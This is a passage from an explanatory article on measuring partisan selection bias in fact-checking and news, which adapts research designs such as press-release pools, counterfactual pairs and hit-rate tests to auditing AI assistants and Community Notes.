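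The *Post* lacked more than a fifth of PolitiFact's picks, even though it had set out to catalog every false claim Trump made. Overlap was much lower with organizations that choose more narrowly. In a random sample of 100 of PolitiFact's Trump checks, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21. The comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days included only 11 PolitiFact statements, six of which the *Post* had checked.

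Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and could match only 749 claims between them. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, studied statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race and found that PolitiFact and the *Post* had both checked only one in 10. An appendix by Lee and colleagues describes Lim's sample as 1,178 checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*. The encyclopedia article *Fact checking* puts the overlap at 77 statements. That is 24% of the *Post*'s checks but under 7% of PolitiFact's, so the overlap rate depends heavily on which outlet's total is the denominator.

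The verdicts, by contrast, agree very well. Lee and colleagues found one conflict in their 749 matched claims, after adjusting for differences in rating scales. Markowitz and colleagues found none in the claims that Snopes or FactCheck.org shared with PolitiFact. Amazeen used such agreement to defend fact-checkers, reasoning that organizations that separately reach the same conclusion are probably right. Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that shared political bias would explain the agreement equally well. He also pointed out that her sample contained very few "true" ratings. If two checkers each called 95% of claims false, independently of one another and of the facts, they would still agree about 90% of the time. Amazeen did report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, and it was a more modest 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

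Tests of accuracy, including agreement on verdicts, can't reveal a slanted choice of claims. The low overlap is more relevant and supports part of the critics' case. PolitiFact's published criteria are whether a statement is verifiable, significant and likely to spread, and whether an ordinary person would wonder if it is true. Thousands of statements meet these criteria, so the choice among them must depend on something else.

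But fact-checkers can choose statements unsystematically without being biased. If two impartial checkers each picked 300 statements at random from 3,000 equally newsworthy ones, they would share about 30, or one in 10, which is close to what Lim found. Uscinski and Butler's charge that fact-checkers lack a system is therefore better supported than the charge that they favor Democrats.

### Including the politicians nobody checked

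*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful test for favoritism. It counts how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress each year from 2018 to 2021, including the majority it never checked.

Earlier work had often looked only at politicians who had received fact-checks. Statisticians call this selecting on the dependent variable, because the researcher uses the outcome to choose which cases to study. Suppose each party has 100 members, and PolitiFact checks 10 members of party A five times each and 25 members of party B twice each. A researcher who counts only the checked members finds an average of five checks for A and two for B, and concludes that A gets two and a half times the scrutiny. But each party received 50 checks in total, or 0.5 per member.

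Greene and colleagues then used regression to compare the parties while holding constant each member's leadership position, news coverage, Facebook activity, years in Congress and share of links to low-quality news sites. Being a Republican was associated with 0.033 more checks a year (95% confidence interval −0.094 to 0.160), so the data give no evidence of a difference. Being a party leader was associated with about two more, and members with more news coverage also received more checks. Overall, 20% of members received 90% of the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined.

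The interval is wide relative to the average of 0.379 checks per member per year. At its upper end, Republicans would have received 0.160 extra checks, about 42% of that average, and at its lower end they would have received 25% fewer. The study rules out a two- or three-to-one difference, but not a moderate tilt in either direction. It also takes news coverage as given, so if reporters paid unequal attention to the parties and PolitiFact followed them, the regression would attribute the resulting difference to prominence.

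The data also leave out presidents, since they cover only Congress, and the critics' recent tallies depend most on Trump. The larger gap is that Greene and colleagues counted checks per politician but did not examine which of a politician's claims PolitiFact chose. Ostermeier never said that PolitiFact checked Republicans more often, and his own count was nearly even, at 191 to 179. He suspected that it chose the shakier Republican statements and the sounder Democratic ones. The study is a good reply to complaints about totals, such as the Media Research Center's count of 32 checks to 11, but equal totals cannot rule out the selection Ostermeier suspected.

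Greene and colleagues propose that PolitiFact check statements from a random sample of politicians across states and levels of seniority. They also propose that it record which statements its staff considered and why they decided not to check the others. An AI assistant could keep such a record far more easily than a newsroom, because software can log every claim it processes.

### Choosing claims by the harm they could do

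Many fact-checkers reject balance between parties as a goal. Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield write that politicians "don't utter falsehoods in neatly symmetrical amounts," and that some claims matter more than others. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main association, promise only not to concentrate "unduly" on one side. This promise is loose, and so is the test Nieminen and Sankari based on it. They asked whether all of PolitiFact's checks targeted a single side, so an organization that aimed 90 percent of its checks at one side would pass.

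Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield surveyed 70 fact-checking organizations in 2025 about how they choose claims to check. 93% said they consider whether a claim could cause specific harm now or soon, 83% consider its reach, and 81% consider the speaker's influence. Only 26% said they consider the claim's political side. Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield also write that fact-checkers tend to check parties in power more than the opposition. The Media Research Center's 2026 count fits that pattern, since a Republican was in the White House. Ostermeier's count doesn't, because Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress for nearly all of his period and received slightly fewer checks.

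In practice, fact-checkers have judged harm informally. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), based on interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers, found that assessing harm was central to their choices but that they typically set priorities ad hoc. The paper proposes questions to make the assessment more structured. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the organization Africa Check, has gone further with a model that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. A study for the UK AI Security Institute is using it in 2026 to assess AI-generated misinformation.

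Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, defines harm as an objectively verifiable injury to a person, a group or society, such as illness, violence, damage to a business or the distortion of public policy. Neither a false belief alone nor a passing emotion counts. The model requires evidence from past research that claims of this type have caused such harm, and evidence from the case itself that the conditions for it exist now. The checker then works through three questions, which lead to a category rather than a number. Cunliffe-Jones illustrates them with the "Pizzagate" story of 2016, which claimed that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a pizza restaurant in Washington, D.C.

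The checker first assesses whether believing the claim would give people a substantively false understanding. At this step, it would drop a report that gets the type of a crashed plane wrong, but it would keep Pizzagate because the central allegation was false.

The checker next judges whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm. It starts by looking for falsehoods that do damage even if nobody believes them, such as clickbait that spreads a computer virus. For other claims, the number of believers needed depends on the harm. A boycott that hurts a large company takes thousands of people, while an armed attack takes one. Many thousands believed Pizzagate, so it easily meets the threshold for violence. Without direct evidence of belief, the checker estimates it from how plausible, simple, familiar and emotional the claim is, and how credible its source seems.

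Last, the checker asks whether those believers are able and motivated to act, now or after more repetition. Anyone could travel to the restaurant, and a person who truly thought children were captive there had a strong motive. Pizzagate therefore belongs in the category of claims that could cause serious harm at once, and a gunman did attack the restaurant.

### Whether judgments of harm can be slanted

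A rule based on harm, like one based on how widely claims spread, can produce unequal flag rates even when it is applied evenly. This could happen if, for instance, more of party A's false claims concern medicines or imminent violence. A critic would then have to object to the rule itself, for example by arguing that a false claim about an opponent's voting record deserves a correction even if nobody gets hurt. Counting verdicts cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what corrections are for.

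Slant can also enter through the scoring, most easily at the question about motive. Suppose 10,000 people believe a false story about a local official. A checker who thinks one believer in 100,000 would turn violent puts the chance of an attack at about 10%. A checker who thinks the rate is one in 10,000 puts that chance at 63%. Nobody can measure such rates well for a particular audience, so checkers will fall back on their impression of the group. If they think one party's supporters are more dangerous, they will score the false claims that circulate among those supporters as more harmful and correct them more often.

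Cunliffe-Jones built the model from 250 claims that fact-checkers had found to be inaccurate or misleading. If those fact-checkers had looked harder at one side, that side's falsehoods would account for more of the documented harms, and later claims that resembled them would more easily meet the requirement for past evidence. "Distortion of public policy" is also open to dispute, because people who like a policy are less inclined to see it as the product of a falsehood.

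Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges part of the difficulty. He writes in the *Database guide* to his examples that some findings involve "complex judgement," and his 2026 article describes consistency between people and organizations as a challenge. He wants experts with different perspectives to review the criteria, and independent researchers to compare the model's forecasts with what later happened. The forecasts are hard to test, though, because a successful correction may prevent the predicted harm. A more direct test would give the same claims to left-leaning and right-leaning scorers, with the speaker's party switched in half the copies, and check whether the harm category changed.

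## The view that selection can be measured as it is in news

Some people think that auditors could settle many disputes about AI fact-checking by borrowing four designs that media scholars use to measure selection in news, instead of arguing over totals. One of these designs, a standard test for bias, gives people the same item with only the party changed. Researchers have tried it on journalists.

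Every design needs a record of the stories that journalists passed over. Without one, researchers can't rule out that a one-sided set of stories is a fair sample of events that happened to favor one party, as the political scientists Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles point out in Good Authority's *Journalists may be liberal but this doesn't affect which candidates they choose*.

### A list of everything on offer

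The most direct solution is to use a complete list that someone else has already made. In the last six weeks of Austria's 2013 election campaign, the parties in parliament issued 1,922 press releases, seeking news coverage. In *Partisan Bias in Message Selection*, Haselmayer, Wagner and Meyer (2017) checked which ones newspapers covered. They dropped releases that had no policy content or named no politician, and counted joint releases once for each sender, which gave them 1,496 messages. They then looked for each message in the next day's issues of eight newspapers.

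Plagiarism-detection software checked about 270,000 pairs of press releases and news reports for overlapping text. Human coders then read the 1,785 pairs it found. A press release counted as covered if a report named its sender as an active speaker and dealt with the same topic.

Haselmayer and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

log-odds that a newspaper covers a release = *a* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *V* + a term for each party + other controls

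*R* is how much the newspaper's readers like the party that sent the release. It comes from a survey of about 3,000 people, who rated their chance of ever voting for each party from 0 to 10. *V* is the release's news value, from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five features:

- The sender is a powerful politician.
- The release attacks a rival.
- The issue is not one of the party's strongest.
- Several parties are discussing the issue that day.
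- The newspaper is already giving the issue a lot of space.

If newspapers chose releases only for their news value, *b* would be zero. The estimate was 0.515, with a standard error of 0.157, so each extra point of reader support multiplied the odds of coverage by about 1.7 (e^0.515). The predicted chance of coverage rose from 1.2% at the lowest level of reader support (*Kurier* readers for the BZÖ, a small splinter party) to 6.4% at the highest (*Der Standard* readers for the Greens). It rose by a similar amount, from 1.5% to 7%, between the lowest and highest news value.

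Newspapers ignored most releases with little news value, whoever sent them, and the bias was concentrated in the most newsworthy ones. In a second model, Haselmayer and colleagues let the effect of reader support vary with news value. The coefficients imply that each additional point of reader support multiplies the odds of coverage by only 1.04 when a release has none of the five features, but by about 2.7 when it has all of them.

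The weak point of this design is its list, which is slanted because it contains only what parties wanted in the papers. A party that hoped to hide a scandal would not issue a press release about it. The controls can also conceal bias. The term for each party allows for some parties being more newsworthy, but if all eight newspapers had neglected the Greens equally, that term would have accounted for the neglect too, and it would not have shown up as bias. The last item in the news-value index raises a similar problem, since a newspaper may be giving an issue space because the issue suits the party its readers like. *b* also doesn't show whose preferences produced the result. Haselmayer and colleagues measured readers' politics and say they cannot rule out that editors' politics were responsible.

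erikgahner.dk's *News as selection bias*, a blog post by a researcher who studies how opinion polls become news, describes several other lists. Journalists are more likely to report polls that show larger changes, and then to present the numbers as change even when every shift is within the margin of error. A researcher could test for partisan selection by adding a variable for which party gained in each poll. Police records can serve as a list of protests. Oliver and Myers found 382 events in such records. Local newspapers had covered 32% of them and favored events that involved conflict.

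The post also argues that news without any selection bias would be a random sample of events, which nobody would want to read. A list therefore supplies the stories that journalists left out, but someone still has to decide which reasons for leaving them out were good. The regression includes those reasons as controls.

### Official figures as a yardstick

Official statistics can sometimes replace a list. A one-point rise in unemployment is an equally large problem whichever party holds the presidency, so coverage should change in the same way. Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, used this idea to study American newspapers from 1996 to 2005, under Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush. They measured the amount of coverage rather than its tone because readers find omissions hard to interpret.

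For each month, they searched each newspaper's archive for stories containing "unemployment" or "jobless" and divided the count by the number of stories containing "and," which stood in for the total. Leaving out some controls, they fitted this equation to each newspaper:

share of stories about unemployment = *a* + *b* × *U* + *c* × *D* + *d* × (*U* × *D*)

*U* is the unemployment rate, and *D* is 1 under a Democratic president and 0 under a Republican. When unemployment rises by one percentage point, coverage changes by *b* under a Republican and by *b* + *d* under a Democrat. A newspaper that played down rising unemployment under Democrats would have a negative *d*.

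The *Fresno Bee* had the most negative value, −0.87. For each extra point of unemployment, the share of its stories about unemployment was 0.87 percentage points lower under Clinton than under Bush. On average, only 1.35% of its stories were about unemployment. The *Bismarck Tribune*, in North Dakota, had the most positive value, 0.46. The *New York Times* was close to neutral at −0.075.

Comparing two presidents also means comparing two periods, so these numbers don't measure each newspaper's bias. Other events may have pushed economic stories out of the papers more often in one period than in the other. Larcinese and colleagues therefore asked only whether newspapers that endorse Democrats have lower values of *d* than newspapers that endorse Republicans. Both groups faced the same events, so a difference between them is harder to attribute to those events.

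Each newspaper received a score based on its endorsements, which was positive if it tended to back Democrats. The *New York Times* scored 0.50 and the *Chicago Tribune* −0.24. In the main regression, which covered 101 newspapers, each additional point on this scale lowered the Democratic slope by 0.122 relative to the Republican one (standard error 0.052). For two newspapers as far apart as the *Times* and the *Tribune*, the predicted difference is 0.09 percentage points in the share of stories for each point of unemployment. That is about 13% of the average newspaper's unemployment coverage, which was 0.689% of its stories.

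Larcinese and colleagues also found that when unemployment rose by one percentage point, the fifth of newspapers that most favored Republicans in their endorsements ran about 10% more stories on unemployment under Clinton than under Bush. The fifth that most favored Democrats ran about 7% fewer.

The pattern did not hold for every economic subject. Coverage of inflation showed no partisan difference, and coverage of the budget deficit followed the politics of a newspaper's market area rather than its endorsements. Even for unemployment, the effect was small and statistically insignificant when the researchers used monthly changes in the rate instead of its level.

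The method can reveal a change within one newspaper if the archive is long enough. Before 1965, the *Los Angeles Times* gave more coverage to high unemployment under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Otis Chandler had become publisher in 1960 and wanted to end the paper's reputation for favoring Republicans. From 1966 to 2005, its coverage of high unemployment no longer differed by the president's party.

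Apart from the small number of presidents, the method's main weakness is that it needs a reliable outside figure, which most subjects of news don't have. Keyword counts also give a front-page investigation the same weight as a passing mention, and when Larcinese and colleagues read a sample of 229 hits, 26 were false positives.

### Comparing outlets with one another

When researchers have neither a list nor a statistic, they can use each outlet's coverage as a standard for the others. The Media Bias Detector, a news-tracking tool from the University of Pennsylvania, does this for large American and British publishers (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, *The Media Bias Detector*, 2025). It began with ten publishers, gathering more than 150,000 of their articles in 2024, and expanded to 21 publishers in May 2025.

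Five times a day, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Eastern time, software saves each publisher's homepage. It ranks the articles by prominence, using their distance from the top of the page, the size of the headline and the presence and size of any images. It downloads the top 30, and a language model labels the top 20. Each article gets one topic and one subtopic from a fixed list, which has 36 topics and 194 subtopics in eight broad categories such as politics, business and health. (Further labels cover tone and political lean.)

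The software also groups articles about the same event. It converts each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, links articles whose lists are very similar, and uses a language model to correct the groups based on the headlines. On October 1, 2024, the day of the vice-presidential debate, it sorted 791 articles into 22 events. Wang and colleagues built a tool on this data with a grid that shows which publishers covered each event. Users can open an event to see which publishers left out a particular fact.

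People check about 150 of the topic labels every day. In June 2025 they reviewed more than 2,500 articles and accepted 86.5% of the topics and 83.1% of the subtopics. Many of the rejected labels were defensible. For example, an article about American involvement in a foreign war could go under either foreign policy or war. But reviewers see the model's label before they judge it, and Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this may influence them. Independent labeling might produce lower scores.

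The basic measure of selection is a share of attention:

share for a topic = an outlet's articles on that topic ÷ all of the outlet's articles

The tool displays these shares side by side. A researcher can summarize the difference between two outlets in one number by adding up the absolute differences between their shares and dividing by two. Statisticians call this number the total variation distance. Suppose one outlet gives 50% of its articles to the election, 20% to immigration and 30% to everything else, while another gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. The differences are 10, 15 and 5 points, so the distance is 15 points. The first outlet would have to move 15% of its articles to other topics to match the second.

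This distance does not show whether the first outlet neglects immigration or the second exaggerates it. Haider and colleagues deliberately give no publisher a bias score, because there is no agreed figure for how much attention a topic deserves. They also can't detect a story that every publisher ignored. Because topics are broad, two outlets could give immigration the same share of coverage while one reported only crimes by immigrants and the other only abuses by border guards.

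Comparing publishers' coverage with their own promises can fill part of the gap. In 2024 the ten original publishers ran more than 8,000 articles about who was winning the presidential race and about 3,000 on all policy topics combined. Comparing the publishers with one another would miss a preference they all share. Haider and colleagues instead compared these totals with news organizations' public statements that they aim to inform citizens about the most important election issues, and found that the totals cast doubt on those statements.

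Comparing a very large group of outlets reduces the problem of shared omissions. Galeazzi and colleagues gathered 353,530 social media posts about vaccines by 682 Italian outlets. Their pool of events included anything that at least one outlet had covered, so an event that all 682 ignored would still be missing. For each outlet, they estimated a propensity to report events that were good for vaccination and a propensity to report events that were bad for it. Their Selection Index is the outlet's distance from the line on which the two propensities are equal. Unlike a distance between two outlets, the index shows which kind of event an outlet favors. Most outlets that fact-checking organizations considered unreliable favored bad events, while most reliable ones were fairly balanced, with a slight preference for good events. These directions depend on the researchers' choice to treat equal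 propensities as balanced.

### Sending journalists the same pitch

An experimenter can avoid the search for missing stories by inventing the stories. Hassell, Holbein and Miles collected the email addresses of more than 13,000 political journalists at American newspapers. They then wrote to them as a candidate for the state legislature who wanted an interview about the campaign. Each journalist heard from either a liberal or a conservative candidate, chosen at random. The measure of bias is a simple subtraction:

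gap = share replying to the conservative − share replying to the liberal

Random assignment makes the two groups of journalists alike on average, and the researchers wrote both emails, so they don't need to control for news value the way Haselmayer and colleagues did.

Journalists were just as likely to reply to the conservative candidate as to the liberal one. In a passage that Salon (2020) quotes from their paper, the researchers conclude that journalists show no liberal or conservative bias in what they choose to cover. Of the journalists who named a side in a survey, eight in ten chose the liberal or Democratic one. Yet according to Good Authority, journalists were no more likely to respond to candidates who shared their ideology.

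A journalist who replies may not publish a story, though, and might accept an interview only to write a hostile piece. In The Conversation's *Claims of ideological bias among the media may be overblown*, the researchers respond to that worry with a separate analysis of coverage of Donald Trump's first 100 days as president, in which a newspaper's ideology made only a small difference to the tone of its coverage. A bigger limitation is that the experiment tests how journalists treat an obscure candidate who approaches them, so it can't show which subjects they go looking for.

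There is some evidence that political preferences affect judgments at that earlier stage. Pashler and Heriot, in *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias*, found that people judge newsworthiness partly by political usefulness. They warn that habits such as asking both sides for comment do not protect against bias in the choice of story.

Hypothetical choices give researchers more control and let them vary more features at once, but what journalists say they would report may differ from what they do report. Helfer and Van Aelst (2015), in *What Makes Party Messages Fit for Reporting?*, showed fictional press releases to political journalists in Switzerland and the Netherlands and varied five news values. According to a summary by Haselmayer and colleagues, surprise made journalists more likely to choose a release, while conflict made no difference.

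### From stories to flags

The parts of these designs have close counterparts in AI fact-checking.

| In news research | In an audit of an assistant |
|---|---|
| Outlet | Assistant |
| Event that could become a story | False claim that the assistant could flag |
| Story | Flag |
| Share of events covered | Flag rate |
| Position on the front page | Prominence of the correction |
| News value | The assistant's stated standard, such as reach or harm |

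Auditors need a new definition of prominence for chat answers, which have no headlines or photographs. They could record how much of the answer the correction takes up and whether it opens the answer or follows several paragraphs of requested text. On X, a Community Note under a post is more prominent than a reply from Grok further down the thread. Two parties' claims could be flagged at the same rate even if corrections appeared at the start of answers for one party and at the end for the other.

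Chat assistants don't face the same space limits as newspapers. A front page has room for only so many stories, so choosing one means leaving out another. An assistant can add a sentence to one answer without removing a correction from any other. Lack of space is therefore a weaker justification for leaving a false claim uncorrected in a chat answer than in a newspaper, though there may be other good reasons, such as a user's request for no commentary.

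### Known pools and experiments carry over well

With a known pool, the auditor can fit nearly the same regression that Haselmayer and colleagues used:

log-odds that the assistant flags a claim = *a* + *b* × (1 if the claim is party A's, 0 if it is party B's) + *c* × reach + *d* × harm + other controls

An assistant is easier to study this way than a newspaper because an auditor can submit the same claim many times. Each Austrian newspaper had one chance to cover a press release, so the result was a single yes or no. If an assistant flags claim A in nine of ten runs and claim B in two of ten, the auditor has found a difference that a single run could easily miss.

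But an audit of one assistant depends more on its controls. With eight newspapers, the researchers could set aside each party's general newsworthiness and ask which papers favored it more than others did. With one assistant, the result is the party coefficient itself, which will include any real difference between the parties' claims that the auditor failed to measure, such as how easy they are to check. The Austrian results are also a reason to estimate *b* separately for trivial and serious claims. If the pool is mostly small errors that the assistant ignores for both parties, the average could hide a large gap among the claims that matter.

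An experiment avoids the dependence on controls. The auditor writes two versions of each false claim, identical except for the speaker's party, called a *counterfactual pair*. Hassell, Holbein and Miles could send each journalist only one version of their pitch, because a journalist who received the same pitch from a liberal and a conservative would notice. An auditor can give an assistant both versions in separate conversations, with no memory carried between them.

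Comparing the two versions of each claim makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose an auditor submits 400 pairs, with these results:

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags both versions | 180 |
| Flags only the version from party A | 34 |
| Flags only the version from party B | 10 |
| Flags neither | 176 |

The flag rate is 53.5% for party A (214 of 400) and 47.5% for party B (190 of 400), a gap of 6 points. If the auditor had used a different set of 400 claims for each party, the margin of error would be about 6.9 points, and the gap could be chance. With paired claims, the 356 that the assistant treated alike for both parties cancel out, and the margin shrinks to about 3.2 points, which puts the gap between roughly 3 and 9 points. Running the same pairs again would reduce the randomness in the assistant's answers, but the auditor would need more claims to find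 out whether the gap extends beyond these 400.

Counterfactual pairs work only for claims that a politician from either party could plausibly make, and they detect only selection that responds to the party label. Suppose an assistant ignores labels but flags false claims about crime more readily than false claims about wages, and party A talks more about crime. The assistant would treat both versions of every pair the same, but party A's flag rate would be higher in ordinary use. A known pool would reveal that difference, so an auditor has good reason to use both designs.

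### Official figures and comparisons carry over badly

No statistical agency publishes a monthly count of each party's false claims, so an auditor has no equivalent of the unemployment rate. The nearest substitutes are fact-checkers' databases and users' reports of misleading posts, but fact-checkers and users also select what to check or report. With a reliable count, an auditor could test whether an assistant's flags rise equally fast for both parties as their false claims spread. Even then, developers replace their models so often that if this relationship changed after an election, the cause might be a new model rather than the change of president.

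Comparing assistants with one another does not require a list of unflagged claims. Suppose parties A and B each make 100 equally serious false claims, and three assistants flag them as follows.

| | A's claims flagged | B's claims flagged | A's share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Assistant 2 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Assistant 3 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Assistants 1 and 2 each flag Party A's false claims at three times the rate of Party B's, and the distance between them is zero. Assistant 3 treats the parties alike and is 25 points away from the other two. Anyone who took the majority as normal would wrongly conclude that Assistant 3 was biased.

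Newspapers have different owners and readers, and some compete by covering what their rivals ignore. Assistants may vary less. If developers train them on much of the same text and they search the same news sites for evidence, they could easily share a slant, and comparing more assistants would not reveal it. Comparison is more useful for finding individual claims to investigate. When one assistant flags a claim and another doesn't, the auditor can check whether the claim is false and whether similar claims from the other party get the same treatment.

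## Telling unequal flagging from unequal falsehood

Suppose an assistant flags 200 of party A's claims in a month and 100 of party B's. Defenders of the assistant will say that A told more falsehoods, and critics will say that the assistant looked harder at A. The count fits both explanations, because it is the product of three numbers (assuming every flag is correct):

flags = claims made × share of claims that are false × flag rate

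Doubling any one of them doubles the flags.

| | Claims made | Share false | Flag rate | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party B | 1,000 | 25% | 40% | 100 |
| Party A, if it talks twice as much | 2,000 | 25% | 40% | 200 |
| Party A, if its claims are false twice as often | 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 200 |
| Party A, if the assistant is twice as ready to flag it | 1,000 | 25% | 80% | 200 |

Only a difference in the flag rate can be selection bias, and only if the assistant's stated standard doesn't explain it. Small differences can also multiply into a large one. If A made 26% more claims, the share that were false was 26% higher, and the flag rate for those false claims was 26% higher, A would again have twice as many flags.

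Auditors can count flags and can often estimate how much each party says. They rarely know how many unflagged claims were false, so they can't separate how often a party's claims are false from how often the assistant flags its false claims. Mosleh and colleagues found a fourfold difference in low-quality links on Twitter. That is an estimate of the combined effect of how much each party says and how often it is false, not of the flag rate.

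The first two factors cancel out when two checkers face the same politicians. If one checker flags 120 of A's claims and 60 of B's, while another flags 80 of each, the first is twice as ready as the second to flag A relative to B. In *Both Judge and Party?*, Louis-Sidois compared the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, which all promise to be nonpartisan but belong to media outlets with different politics. They were less likely to check people and groups politically aligned with their own outlet. Differences in what people said can't explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show which of the six, if any, was neutral.

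### A test borrowed from police searches

Researchers who study police searches have the same gap in their data. They know how many drivers of each race the police searched, but not how many of the drivers who weren't searched were carrying drugs or weapons. The economist Gary Becker suggested a test, originally for bank loans, that avoids this problem by comparing how often the decisions succeed. For searches, this means comparing *hit rates*, the share of searches that find something. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, more of those searches should find nothing.

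In fact-checking, the hit rate is the share of checked claims that prove to be false. A checker who investigates party A's claims on a slight suspicion, but party B's only when they look very doubtful, should have a lower hit rate for A. An auditor can compare hit rates without a list of the claims that nobody checked, but does need a record of the checks that found nothing wrong. If the auditor has only the flags, and all of them are correct, the hit rate is 100% for both parties.

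The test can fail when the parties differ in how many borderline claims they make. Suppose each party makes 1,000 claims, and the assistant checks any claim that looks at least 30% likely to be false, whoever made it.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that look 90% likely to be false | 200 | 50 |
| Claims that look 40% likely to be false | 50 | 50 |
| Claims checked | 250 | 100 |
| Checked claims that prove false | 180 + 20 = 200 | 45 + 20 = 65 |
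| Hit rate | 80% | 65% |

The assistant used the same bar of suspicion for A's and B's claims. B's hit rate was lower because half of B's checked claims were borderline, compared with a fifth of A's. A lower hit rate can therefore wrongly suggest that the assistant checks B's claims on weaker suspicion, because the rate is an average over every claim above the bar, while bias depends on where the bar is. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and concluded that this problem can make comparisons of hit rates misleading in practice.

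The test can also miss real bias, as *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) points out. Suppose B also makes 50 claims that look 70% likely to be false, and the assistant now checks B's claims only if they look at least 50% likely to be false. It checks 100 of B's claims, and 80 prove false (45 + 35). B's hit rate is 80%, the same as A's, even though the assistant ignores borderline claims from B that it would check from A.

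Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, propose a stricter, combined test, which indicates bias against a group only if officers search that group more often and those searches succeed less often. They prove that such a finding is correct if the ratio between the two groups' numbers rises or falls steadily as suspicion increases. This condition is likely to hold if guilt is about equally hard to judge in both groups. In 2.8 million California police stops, the ordinary hit-rate test indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies, while the combined test showed consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities. In the table above, the assistant checks A more often but also has a higher hit rate for A, so the combined test correctly shows no proof of bias against either party.

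An auditor of an AI assistant may be able to avoid the problem by finding the assistant's threshold for checking a claim. If the assistant scores each claim before deciding whether to check it, the auditor can compare the lowest scores that led to a check on each party's claims. Police departments have no comparable record of how suspicious an officer was.

### Republicans and Democrats in Community Notes

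Community Notes data allow a rough hit-rate test, in which a proposed note is the search and a "helpful" rating is the hit. Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 English-language notes that called a post misleading, covering 162,228 posts by 39,140 users. Contributors wrote the notes between January 2023 and June 2024, before X opened the program to AI note writers.

The researchers identified each user's party using two methods based on whom the user follows or is connected to. If the two results differed or one was missing, they used GPT-4o mini to classify the user's party from their 500 most recent posts. The study included only users for whom at least two of the three methods gave the same result.

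| | Republican posts | Democratic posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 131,100 | about 87,200 | 1.50 |
| Share of those notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The headline figure of 2.3 is therefore the product of two gaps of similar size. The paper describes it as a ratio of posts, but the totals count notes, so a post with two helpful notes counts twice. The ratio also depends on how the researchers identified users' parties. It falls to 1.7 with one of the network methods alone and to 2.1 with the other.

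Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans post more, which would raise the first factor in the formula. They drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts from 2014 to 2024 containing the word "the," and found that Democrats still posted more than Republicans even after Elon Musk bought the platform. This is good evidence about the number of posts, but it is little evidence about how many people saw them. If Republican posts with factual claims reached more readers, they would have had more chances to attract a note.

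They also considered whether Democrats might be overrepresented among the people who write and rate notes. If so, Republican posts should attract many weak notes that fail to win support from both sides, and the Republican share should be smaller among helpful notes than among proposed ones. It was larger, at 70% compared with 60%. The difference in success rates also remained after they controlled for the topic and for the user's verified status, follower count and number of posts.

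Under the hit-rate test, these figures suggest a lower bar for notes on Democratic posts. They are evidence against the specific complaint that note writers produced the gap by flagging Republicans' accurate posts. But Gaebler and Goel's combined test is inconclusive, because Republican posts had both more notes and a higher hit rate. If Republicans posted more blatant falsehoods, as party A did in the example, their hit rate would be higher even if the bar for notes was the same for both parties or somewhat lower for Republicans.

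A helpful rating is also a poor substitute for a finding that the post was false. Purnell points out that most proposed notes never get a verdict. Of 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts, 13 were rated helpful. The other 998 may have been wrong or unnecessary, or Biden's supporters may have blocked some that were correct. Such blocking could produce the overall gap between the parties on its own. For example, the observed rates would result if 20% of the notes proposed on each party's posts were correct, and 52% of the correct notes on Republican posts were rated helpful, compared with 34% of those on Democratic posts.

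There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the program, describes a test on more than 15,000 simulated datasets in which the rating algorithm was highly sensitive to biased raters, such as those who mark down notes by political opponents. But the review also cites evidence that ideological bias is much weaker on nonpolitical posts. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans wrote 73.3% of the flagged posts on politics and still wrote 66.9% of those outside politics, health, science and the economy, which limits how much raters' politics can explain.

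Science 2.0's opinion piece *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often* makes the most basic objection, that Republicans are only "caught twice as often." The piece contains mistakes, including a suggestion that the researchers had never seen the rating algorithm, which X publishes, but it is right about this gap in the evidence. Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading content. To show that from flags, they would need to know how many misleading posts by each party received no note. They had a random sample of posts by both parties but used it only to count each party's posts. Having people check the accuracy of some posts from the study period would have allowed them to estimate how many misleading posts went unflagged.

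Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the flag rate in *Request a Note*. They started with 98,685 English posts that at least five users had asked Community Notes contributors to address, of which 53.6% received a note. GPT-4.1 scored how misleading each post was. Among posts with similar scores and other features, those from the most right-leaning accounts had about 11% higher odds of receiving a note than those from the most left-leaning. That would raise a 50% chance to about 53%, a much smaller difference than a ratio of 2.3.

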